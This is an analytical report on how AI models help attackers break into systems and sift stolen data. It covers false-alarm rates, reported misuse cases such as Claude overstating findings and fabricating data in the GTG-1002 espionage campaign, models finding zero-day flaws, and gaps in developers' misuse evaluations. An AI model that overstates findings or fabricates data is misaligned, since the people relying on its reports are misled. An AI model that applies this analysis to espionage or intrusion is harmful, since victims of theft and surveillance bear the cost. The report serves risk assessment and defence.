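Checking against different evidence is more promising than asking for a second opinion. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models spot fabricated references in academic papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of the real references. Letting it search databases raised that rate slightly, because it tended to treat a paper's absence from one database as proof of fabrication. When a simple program checked the databases first and passed only the unresolved cases to the model, the combination wrongly flagged 4% of the real references and still caught 97% of the fakes.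 Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they regard these results as the best case. A thief could do something similar by looking up names in a stolen staff directory before asking a model whether an email matters.

### Accuracy in large document reviews

The best recent figures again come from American litigation. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a test on 45,004 documents from the archive of Mallinckrodt, an opioid manufacturer. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data. An expert had read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 relevant. The AI tool found 87.7% of these. Of all the documents it flagged, 28.6% were relevant, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 17% of the irrelevant ones. A team of reviewers using older software found 64.4% of the relevant documents,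 and 39.2% of those they flagged were relevant.

Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR*, a commentary on the study, that the AI review took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while the team took 1,123 hours. But the 18 hours did not include reading the roughly 10,000 documents the AI flagged. Lawyers can hand surplus documents to the other side, but a spy looking for an answer has to read them, which would take another 200 hours.

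A false-alarm rate of 17% would produce about 170,000 irrelevant documents in the million-document archive. That rate is probably too pessimistic for most searches of stolen mail, because the Redgrave test required a fine legal distinction between documents showing compliance with drug-marketing rules and documents showing a breach of them. Cormack and Grossman also cite a 2009 test on 569,034 emails, of which at most 1.5% were relevant to any one question. Precision in that test was 67 to 88%, so the false-alarm rate must have been below 1%.

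The 2009 result predates language models, so it again raises the question of how much uplift they provide. On the Redgrave documents, Cormack and Grossman's own older software roughly matched the AI tool after learning from 2,000 human decisions. One person would need about 40 hours to make those decisions, compared with 18 to instruct the AI. The gap could be wider for a thief looking for 100 relevant documents among a million, who may struggle to find enough examples to teach the software.

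False alarms also tend to be near misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that the items wrongly flagged by models looking for rule-breaking content were mostly borderline and rarely harmless. In Norvane's mail, the false leads would probably be messages about the lowest price for some other ship, which a reader can't dismiss at a glance.

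People also disagree about near misses. Redgrave's reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, and he rejected 61% of those they accepted. When the researchers showed him the AI's reasons for flagging documents he had rejected, he changed ten to relevant and six more to borderline. Cameron notes that nobody can tell whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him. A tired analyst who reads a model's explanation before reading the email could be just as easy to persuade.

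Precision can also vary widely between subjects, which a single figure doesn't show. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a model-based system that sorted reports of AI security incidents into categories. It was right 93% of the time for two categories and 13% of the time for another, and the researchers learned this only by checking hundreds of its decisions by hand.

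Omissions are harder to catch than false alarms, because a reader can check a stated fact against its source but has to read the whole file to find a missing one. A standard quality check by the Redgrave team indicated that the team had found 100% of the relevant documents, when it had actually found 64%. *Gavel* (2026) tested 12 models on summarising long legal cases and found that they mostly failed by leaving facts out rather than inventing them. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 64% of the expected facts in the shortest cases but only 48% in the longest, though its precision did not fall.

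### Invented findings in the GTG-1002 campaign

There is much less evidence from real operations. The clearest account is Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude. According to the report, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

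Anthropic did not count the errors or estimate how much time they lost the operators. In one database theft, a person spent at most 20 minutes reviewing several hours of Claude's work. Either most claims were quick to check, or the operators let some errors through, or they did more checking where Anthropic couldn't see it. A bad password fails at the first login, and a web search can show that a supposed discovery was already public, but an exaggerated judgement of a document's importance is much more likely to go unnoticed.

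By 2026, some attackers had built checks into their software. Anthropic found that GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, had each finding retested to confirm that it gave working access before it went into a report. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters tested stolen keys in batches before using or selling them. GTG-50029, the hacktivist behind the "fafsearch" search engine, had agents vet findings from different AI models.

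Anthropic does not mention invented findings in its accounts of that year's hacking and surveillance cases. Newer models may invent less, the checks may have caught the errors, or Anthropic may not have reported them. The tests of keys and logins concern access, which a computer can check by trying them.

### From passwords to a government's intentions

The cost of checking depends on what the model produced:

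| Output | Cheapest check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A password | Try it | Very little, though a failed login may set off an alarm |
| A price in an email | Open the email | Whether the writer meant it, or the board later changed it |
| The name behind an anonymous account | Compare it with other records | Someone else who fits equally well |
| A summary of a mailbox | Open the messages it cites | Anything it left out |
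| A government's intentions | Find another source, or wait | A change of plan, or a source repeating the same rumour |

If the 10,094 flagged items were passwords, a program trying one per second could test them all in under three hours, provided the system didn't lock it out, so a precision of only 1% would hardly matter. If they were claims about a government's intentions, even 47% precision would leave an analyst with 190 claims, about half of them false, and no quick way to tell which.

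Citations make checking easier but don't solve this problem. Cameron, crediting Grossman, notes that a citation shows the model looked at the right document, not that it understood it.

### Who pays for a mistake

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that attackers have to worry about false positives just as defenders do. If a lead has a probability p of being good, a good one earns G and a bad one costs C, then it is worth pursuing only if

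p × G > (1 − p) × C

or, equivalently, p > C / (G + C). At the 0.94% precision of the first example, acting on every flag pays only if a success is worth more than 105 times the cost of a failure. When good targets become rarer, the attacker has to keep to the surest ones. Herley calculated that a tenfold drop in their share of the population can cut the number of victims found a thousandfold. This is also his explanation for the absurd stories in scam emails. They put off sceptical people, whose replies would only waste the scammer's time.

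An extortionist can also use only the secrets they are most sure of. A mistaken threat may cost them one payment, but they can usually try other victims. A false claim can also cost the victim money to investigate, or harm an employee it wrongly implicates.

A spy service has fewer chances to correct a mistake. If Norvane's real floor is 440 million kroner and the service tells the minister 410, the state-owned yard may bid 409 and give up about 30 million unnecessarily. If the real floor is 395, the same bid may lose the contract. Because so much depends on one number, it makes sense for an analyst to spend days checking a single email, which uses up some of the labour the model saved on reading.

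For a secret police force, C is low because most of the harm falls on the people it wrongly names. If the police value catching a real dissident ten times as much as avoiding a wrongful arrest, they gain on average from any arrest with a better than 1 in 11 chance of being right. At that threshold, they arrest ten wrong people for every dissident. Including the harm to those ten people in C would raise the threshold sharply, but the police have little reason to include it.

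Combining more data doesn't necessarily protect innocent people. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks everyone against 1,000 suspicious indicators, such as having visited a certain place, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator. Although it is practically impossible to match 15 particular indicators by chance, about 226 innocent people in a million would match at least 15 of the 1,000. At that rate, there would be about 5,650 false matches among the 25 million SIM cards that Mali's Lakana 360 system monitors.

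Raising the threshold to 20 matches would cut those 5,650 to about nine, but the system would miss more real targets. Pollanen argues that the problem returns as a system collects more data. He also assumes that matches are independent, but neighbours and relatives go to many of the same places, so real systems would probably flag more innocent people than he calculated.

Even police who answer to courts and legislators look into many people without finding grounds to go further. According to *Oversight Efforts of Opening and Conducting Assessments Should be Strengthened*, a 2026 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), the FBI opened and closed about 127,000 "assessments" from 2018 to 2024, which are inquiries that need no particular factual basis. About 14% of what the FBI calls Type I and II assessments became investigations. The rest weren't necessarily mistakes, but agents had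 to spend time on them. A service that acts on its leads without checking them first avoids this work, but the people it wrongly names suffer for its errors.

Some users don't want accurate leads. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Anthropic reported that Claude refused.

### What newer models change

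Newer models raise fewer false alarms, at least on the fake-reference test. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of real references as fake, GPT-5.4 23%, and Claude Opus 4.7 15%. If 2% of references were fake, about 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right, compared with 11% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini 2.5 Pro would reach 16%, but only by missing half the fakes. The newer models also did better on papers published after their training. This matters for stolen mail because it is nearly always new to the model, though reading an email depends less on memory than recognising a reference does.

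A cheaper model can lower the cost of reading stolen data but raise the cost of checking what it flags. Kim and colleagues found that small open-weight models flagged more than 95% of all the references, so a person would have had to check almost all of them. A thief who saves $5,500 by choosing a cheaper model could easily lose more than that in the time people spend checking its results.

Checking is therefore becoming the bottleneck in searches for rare documents, but a much smaller one than reading was. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, checking takes a hundredth of the hours that reading everything would. At 0.1%, it would take about 22 hours, which Norvane's six quick readers could finish in a morning. Checking is hardly a bottleneck for passwords and keys, because software does it, but it remains a serious one for judgements about what people mean or intend.

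## How AI's help with analysis compares with its help in breaking in

A suspected software flaw is nearly as easy to check as a password. A model can run the program and see whether it crashes, without taking up anyone's time. Conclusions drawn from stolen mail can seldom be checked this way. AI is therefore naturally better suited to breaking in than to analysis, and in 2026 models became very good at finding flaws.

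### Flaws that people had missed for decades

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but released it only to selected partners, largely because of its ability to attack software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that, when a user asked, the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It also wrote exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Security researchers call an exploit for an unknown flaw a zero-day exploit because the software's maker has had no days to prepare a fix.

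One of the flaws was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. An attacker could have used it to crash any OpenBSD machine that answered network connections. The search that found it cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, had escaped human reviewers and automated tests for 16 years, although the researchers thought attackers would struggle to exploit it.

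Anthropic's models improved abruptly at exploiting software flaws with Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 took control of none.

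These results don't measure uplift, because expert hackers can write exploits too. A better sign of uplift is that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. Engineers at an AI company aren't typical novices, but few of them could have done this alone.

False alarms were rare. When the researchers sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, every one was real. Defenders were still slowed by the work people had to do. Someone had to validate each report before sending it, and software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the possible flaws when Anthropic published its results. An attacker needs only one working flaw and doesn't have to report it.

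In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried about the model's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks. Stronger models followed within months. In June, CyberScoop reported that Western intelligence agencies expected hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak to become widely available within the year, despite the companies' attempts to restrict them.

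AI may also help attackers decrypt data they have already intercepted. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials said that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Breaking encryption is part of gaining access, but it would also make AI's help with analysis more useful to an intelligence service with years of encrypted intercepts, because the service would have far more to read.

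### From tests to real attacks

Real attackers were slower to benefit. In February 2026, Google had not seen state hackers gain any breakthrough ability from AI. In May, it reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The exploit let criminals bypass two-factor authentication, the extra login step after a password, on a popular system administration tool. They planned to use it against many organisations at once, but Google alerted the tool's maker, which may have stopped them.

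Google was highly confident that a model had helped, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The exploit would have made stolen passwords more useful, but it worked only for someone who already had a valid user name and password.

Google also found that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

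The clearest case of spies using AI to find unknown flaws is GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group whose AI agents collected American military publications. Anthropic found that one of the group's automated workflows searched for flaws in network equipment and yielded more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The group also used its own laboratory to confirm several unknown flaws in a major security product, and it built working exploits for several families of network and security equipment. At least one of its two undergraduates had prior experience, having interned at a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

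The group's known results were more modest than its collection of security flaws. Anthropic did not report how many of the dozen possible zero-days were real. The group targeted about 50 organisations and tried its exploits on equipment belonging to several governments, but Anthropic doesn't attribute any of the group's successful thefts or break-ins to a zero-day. Some of the intrusions began with weak or stolen passwords.

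By autumn, the evidence from real attacks was stronger. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns of intrusions at machine speed by attackers using Artex and similar AI hacking tools. In November, Google described what it considered the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that an AI framework, without human input, attacked flaws that software makers had already fixed. Such attacks work on organisations that are slow to install updates. They are also easy to detect. Otto writes that the hackers' tools left obvious traces because they favoured speed over stealth. A spy who wants to read someone's mail for years would not accept that risk, though a criminal may.

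The most serious and most recent allegation appeared in the *New York Times* on 4 December. Citing American officials, the newspaper wrote that suspected Chinese hackers had used Artex to get into a number of federal agencies, and that some of the sensitive networks on which the CIA and the FBI rely were among those breached. Reuters, whose summary appears in the Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, could not verify the report. If the report is right, AI has helped a state break into some of the networks where access matters most.

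On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that new models would transform both attack and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They said AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They advised organisations to expose fewer systems, install updates faster, deal with outdated software, restrict who can log in and rehearse their response to a breach.

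The statement does not mention the analysis of stolen data. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), linked the warning specifically to AI's ability to find and exploit flaws. But the statement, like the earlier British assessments, is advice on keeping attackers out, so its focus is weak evidence of where AI helps most.

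### How much a new way in is worth

An exploit is worth little to an attacker who can already get in. Suppose phishing or a stolen password gets an attacker into a target with probability e, and AI supplies an exploit that works with probability x. If the two are independent, the exploit raises the chance of getting in by

(1 − e) × x

A zero-day exploit that works half the time adds only 5 percentage points to the hackers' chance of getting in if phishing already works nine times in ten, but 45 points if phishing works one time in ten. The hackers who robbed Norvane, the fictional shipbuilder, got in because a bid manager opened a document, so a zero-day would have helped them very little. It would help much more against an intelligence agency's classified network.

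Most known victims are more like Norvane. Britain's cyber security agency traced most recent incidents at large organisations to familiar methods. Anthropic similarly found that the attacks in its September 2026 report on misuse relied on stolen passwords, phishing, exposed services and equipment without the latest updates, and that none depended on an entirely new technique. The closest to an exception was the attack by GTG-50029, the hacktivist behind the "fafsearch" search engine. Claude helped that hacker exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and the exploit worked on at least four sites.

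Anthropic concluded that the risk from AI was "more pronounced across the cyber kill chain" than in developing exploits. This gives only limited support to the claim about analysis, because most of the kill chain is about gaining access, so Anthropic was mainly comparing one part of breaking in with the rest. Anthropic also listed data processing among the kinds of work that attackers now hand over to AI, along with reconnaissance, exploitation and building tools, but it didn't rank them.

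The argument that breaking in is easy is also incomplete, because it applies to one target at a time. A zero-day in a widely used product can give attackers access to thousands of networks at once, and a stolen password can sometimes give them nearly as much. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Each organisation might have been easy to break into separately, but a small group could not have broken into so many by hand in a day and a half.

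Defenders can make an exploit useless by fixing the flaw it relies on, and they can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In their assessment of Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, though perhaps after a turbulent period. Victims of data theft have no similar remedy once a thief has copied their data. AI may therefore help attackers analyze stolen data for longer than it helps them find flaws.

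### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

Individual cases can't show how common each use is. The best count comes from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They extracted 13,873 observed actions from summaries of what the accounts had done and matched each one to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' methods.

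| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware and other tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Gathering data from a victim's machine | 55.9% |
| Moving between machines | 6.5% |

If the figures are taken at face value, attackers use AI mainly to prepare for break-ins and avoid getting caught. The use closest to analysis is gathering data from a victim's machine, but this doesn't necessarily involve any analysis. For example, an attacker might ask Claude for a program that copies every file.

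The mix of techniques changed a little between the first and second halves of the year. Use of Claude to list the accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%, and automated exfiltration rose by 6.2%. Tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle, and the most common techniques stayed largely the same. But the shift is in the direction one would expect if attackers were increasingly using models inside networks, where analyzing what they find leads to further access.

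The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose much more, from 33% to 56%. Part of the increase may have come from better detection. The rating adds up points for the attacker's intent and skill, the model's ability to help, and the actual or potential damage, so it isn't a measure of harm. Guru and colleagues explain that a high score means a case deserves attention, and doesn't predict that the attack will succeed.

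The study is a poor test of whether AI helps more with analysis than with access. ATT&CK describes what attackers do to their victims' systems and has no category for reading stolen data. The researchers also chose accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. Someone who used Claude only to summarise stolen mail would have left few actions to match, and could easily have been missing from the sample.

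A count of techniques also doesn't measure how much work each one involved. Writing a ten-line program and sorting 600,000 messages could each appear as one entry. GTG-1002, the Chinese group that had Claude carry out most of an espionage campaign, got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Since the number of techniques is a poor measure of risk, their distribution across stages is unlikely to be a good measure of uplift.

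### Analysis that investigators cannot see

Suppose attackers use AI 1,000 times to break into systems and 1,000 times to analyze the data they have stolen. If investigators detect 30% of the uses for breaking in and 3% of the uses for analysis, they will record 300 cases of the first and 30 of the second. The published record would then show ten times as many uses for breaking in as for analysis, even though the actual numbers were equal.

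The detection rates are unknown, but the rate for analysis must be lower than the rate for breaking in. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident response company, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, but such investigations seldom reach the attacker's own computer.

AI's help in breaking in can be easier for outsiders to detect than its help with analysis. Google recognised AI's style in the exploit for the zero-day it reported in May, even though it did not believe the attackers had used its own model, Gemini. A report that a model wrote for a foreign minister might have the same textbook style, but no outsider would read it.

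AI developers see some of the analysis of stolen data, but only when it runs on their own platforms, and attackers can move analysis elsewhere more easily than hacking. Open-weight models are already good at sorting text and linking accounts, and the work can run slowly on a private machine for weeks. Attackers also use open-weight models to break in, but the victim may still notice those attacks.

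Attackers can hide behind other customers even on an AI developer's platform. GTG-50029 ran its campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so its activity appeared to come from the keys' legitimate owners.

Observation bias is a good reason to distrust a tally of cases, but it is not evidence that much hidden analysis exists. The lack of reports would be explained equally well if attackers left most stolen files unread. Better reasons to expect hidden analysis are that intelligence services have long had more material than they could read, and that reading a million emails with AI now costs between $70 and a few thousand dollars.

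### Major states, small states, criminals and lone hackers

The counts are unreliable, so asking what AI adds for different attackers is more useful. The answer can depend on whether we measure labour saved, harm added or new abilities.

A major intelligence service already has hackers, exploit developers and linguists, so AI mostly saves it labour. It probably saves more in analysis than in breaking in, because every theft adds more to read, while one good exploit can be reused in many thefts. AI also saves work on gaining access. For example, GTG-20006, the Russian group that stole a drone vision system, had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it.

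Whether AI does more harm by helping with analysis or with breaking in depends on the target. A major intelligence service could already get into ordinary companies, such as the makers of drone components, so faster analysis of stolen data adds more there. But it may have had no way into a rival's classified network. If Artex did help Chinese hackers get into the CIA's and FBI's systems, it could have given them secrets that weren't in any of the data China had already stolen. A major service is therefore more likely to gain new abilities from AI's help with breaking in than from its help with analysis.

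A small state can often watch its own people without breaking into any systems. Mali's Lakana 360 system takes its data from the country's telephone networks. The intelligence service lacked the programmers and analysts to use that data, and AI helped make up for both shortages. To spy on foreign targets, a state must first break in, but it may be able to buy the means from a commercial spyware vendor. The vendor is less likely to supply people who can read the stolen messages, so analysis may be the scarcer skill abroad as well, though no published case has tested this.

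For criminals, access usually matters more than analysis. Payment card records and passwords need little interpretation, but reaching them in an unfamiliar system is hard. In one breach, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Another criminal, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, adapting one successful method to each. AI saved labour here by doing the same work in many places at once. It also explained systems that the criminals did not understand, which let them rob companies they might otherwise have given up on.

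Extortion tailored to each victim is the main exception, although nobody has shown that AI increases what victims pay. GTG-50020 sought $1.5 to $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of one victim's data, either from the victim or from a buyer, and Anthropic did not report that anyone paid.

A lone operator gains the most new abilities. Anthropic wrote that campaigns like GTG-50029's would have required many skilled people a year earlier. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) attributes a similar view to Google. Among other material, GTG-50029 stole a mailbox of 15,000 messages. If the messages averaged 300 words, one person would need about 300 hours to read them, while Claude Haiku 5.5 could do it for about a dollar.

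The hacktivist had to steal that mailbox before having it read, so access seems to have mattered more. But much of the data in fafsearch came from other people's breaches. Someone with no hacking skill could collect old leaks, build a similar search engine with AI and do serious harm without breaking into anything. All of AI's help to that person would be with analysis and programming.

The table gives the stage in which AI probably helps each attacker more:

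| Attacker | Labour saved | Harm added | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major state service | Analysis | Analysis for ordinary targets, access for the best defended | Access |
| Small state | Analysis | Analysis at home, uncertain abroad | Analysis at home, uncertain abroad |
| Criminal group | Access | Access | Access |
| Lone operator | Access | Both, since each depends on the other | Access, or analysis if the data has already leaked |

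These judgements are based on a small number of cases. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and no one has published how many hours any of these attackers spent on each stage.

### The claim that survives

The modest claim that AI gives attackers substantial help with analysis still holds as AI gets better at finding software flaws, because a model that can break into an operating system is no worse at reading stolen email.

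Whether AI helps more with analysis or with breaking in depends on the attacker and the data. It probably helps more with analysis when an attacker already has more data than its staff can read, as is the case for large intelligence services and for police forces with access to their own country's networks. It probably helps more with breaking in when the attacker has no data yet, or when the data is valuable without much reading, as is the case for most criminals and many lone hackers.

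The boldest claim is that AI changes what attackers can achieve more through analysis than through any other stage. This became harder to defend during 2026. In February, Google had seen no breakthroughs by state hackers, but by November it had described an attack that ran without human help. No comparably strong new evidence had appeared about analysis. The claim remains plausible for states that watch large populations, because they already have the data and lacked enough people to examine it.

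If AI gets better at breaking in, analysis could still become more important, because criminals who copied ten times as many mailboxes would face the kind of backlog of unprocessed material that intelligence services have had since the Berlin Tunnel.

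## What misuse evaluations measure and what they leave out

AI developers test new models for dangerous skills and use the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs before release. Their tests for cyber misuse mostly measure whether a model can break into computer systems, and rarely measure how well it can tell an attacker what stolen files mean.

### Puzzles, exploits, simulated networks and human trials

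The most common test is capture the flag (CTF), a type of puzzle human hackers use for training and contests. The tester hides a short string of text, called the flag, in a deliberately flawed program, website or file, and the model has to retrieve it. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes a typical set of tests: security quizzes, 40 CTF puzzles and studies with human experts. In each puzzle, the model gets a program, a web address or a recording of network traffic.

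A capture-the-flag puzzle built on recorded network traffic tests analysis on a small scale, because the player starts with the data already collected. But the player knows that there is a flag and can usually recognise it on sight, while an attacker with a stolen mailbox may not know whether it contains anything useful.

CTF scores have risen quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one set of challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. Developers now also test whether models can attack real software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in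 V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws.

Simulated networks test whether a model can combine many steps into one attack. Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University found that models with no special security training could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines. The models used Incalmo, a toolkit that turned their plans into computer commands.

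Trials that compare people with and without AI come closest to measuring uplift. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) studied whether Meta's Llama 3 405b, used as a chat assistant, made novice and experienced attackers faster or more skilled. RAND ran a similar trial with chatbots from August 2025 and found no statistically significant uplift. Participants almost never solved the harder puzzles, even with eight hours and a chatbot.

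RAND's result was soon out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same puzzles to Claude Code with very little guidance. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. A trial of people using a chatbot can therefore badly underestimate what the same people could do with an agent a few months later.

### The developers' cyber thresholds

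Some developers set thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development.

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Write working zero-day exploits that work remotely against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites |
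| OpenAI, Critical | Find flaws and write zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in version 3.4 of its policy |

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. In August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

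Skill at analysing stolen data would not make a model Critical, because both routes to that threshold require attacking systems. It might count towards High, since a model that sorts stolen passwords helps with an intrusion. But OpenAI limits this part of the definition to operations "aimed at real-world effects", which fits sabotage better than covertly reading data. The capability tests it described for Astra all covered finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's strongest models have already reached High because of their hacking skills, so the ambiguity matters mainly for smaller models that can analyse text well but lack those skills.

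OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber risk more broadly, including AI that significantly increases the potential impact of attacks. Better analysis of stolen data could have that effect. However, the definition describes a category of risk without setting a skill level that a model could be tested against.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could commit sabotage, and one for automated research. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence, and Anthropic addresses other misuse through its usage rules. Analysing stolen data therefore crosses no threshold. Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in every major web browser, which crosses no threshold either, but Anthropic still restricted the model's release,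 so a developer can act on a risk without a formal threshold for it.

Google DeepMind designs safeguards under its Frontier Safety Framework. Its researchers have also proposed measuring cyber danger by how much AI reduces an attacker's costs, which could in principle include the cost of analyzing stolen data. They did not say how large a reduction would make a model dangerous, so their method alone can't determine whether skill at analysis would be enough to do so.

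### What 13 famous attacks would cost

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is dangerous mainly because it could make the expensive stages of a cyber attack cheap. The researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and zero-day attacks. They then identified the stages that cost attackers most and selected tests of whether a model could carry them out.

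The researchers asked ten of Google's hacking experts to estimate the resources needed to repeat 13 major attacks without AI, including the thefts from OPM, Anthem, Equifax and Marriott. The researchers called any stage that took at least 10% of an attack's resources a bottleneck, so one attack could have several.

| Stage of the kill chain | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
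|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

These averages suggest that most of the cost comes before the attacker reaches the data. But one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, was very different. Without it, the average share for actions on objectives falls from 17.6% to 11%, and the average cost of that stage falls from $525,000 to $16,500. If the averages cover all 13 attacks, as they appear to, the share for SolarWinds must have been about

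13 × 17.6% − 12 × 11% = 97%

By the same calculation, that stage cost about $6.6 million. The SolarWinds hackers used a tampered software update to get into many organisations, so they had far more to do after the break-in than before it. A model that did all the work of the last stage at no cost would save about a ninth of the cost of a typical attack on the list, but nearly all the cost of the SolarWinds attack.

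That estimate doesn't isolate the cost of analysis. The "actions on objectives" phase includes searching networks and copying files, and the experts may not have counted reading the files afterwards. The estimate still suggests that tests of an AI's ability to break in are least informative about large spying campaigns, where analysis could matter most.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that attackers have used AI to identify sensitive documents in large stores of data. But for the last stage, they tested only techniques for getting data out, such as automated exfiltration. The closest they came to testing triage was a skill they called "artifact prioritization", which they grouped with reconnaissance.

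The researchers' model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of 50 puzzles, a result that has little bearing on current models. They concluded that other evaluators had neglected skills such as avoiding detection and staying inside a network. Although they looked for gaps along the whole attack chain, they did not list reading stolen data as one.

### Reading a map of the network

MITRE, the organisation behind the ATT&CK database, has tested one kind of analysis. Its paper *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes three tests of a model's usefulness to attackers. In one, a model is given data already collected from a network and must say what the data shows. In another, models attack a simulated network. In the third, they answer multiple-choice questions about hacking, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, got more than 90% right.

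*What Lies Beneath the Surface* (Kouremetis, Dotter and Byrne, 2024) describes a test that uses BloodHound, free software that maps which accounts can reach which machines on a Windows network. A program generates a random network, and BloodHound runs 12 of its standard searches on it, such as finding the groups that high-value targets belong to. The model being tested gets each search as a plain-language request, along with about 32,000 tokens of data, and must find the answers in that data. Its score depends on how many of its answers match BloodHound's.

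This test measures analysis, since the model doesn't have to break into anything. It can't show uplift, because BloodHound already gives the right answers for free. A program generated the network, so the researchers have a complete answer key, which they could never get for a real stolen mailbox.

Even these tidy tasks were difficult for some older models. To help defenders, Nguyen and Vu trained the open-weight model Mixtral to turn plain-language questions into database searches. The training raised its share of correct answers on ten such tasks from 34% to only 42%.

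### From a test score to a risk

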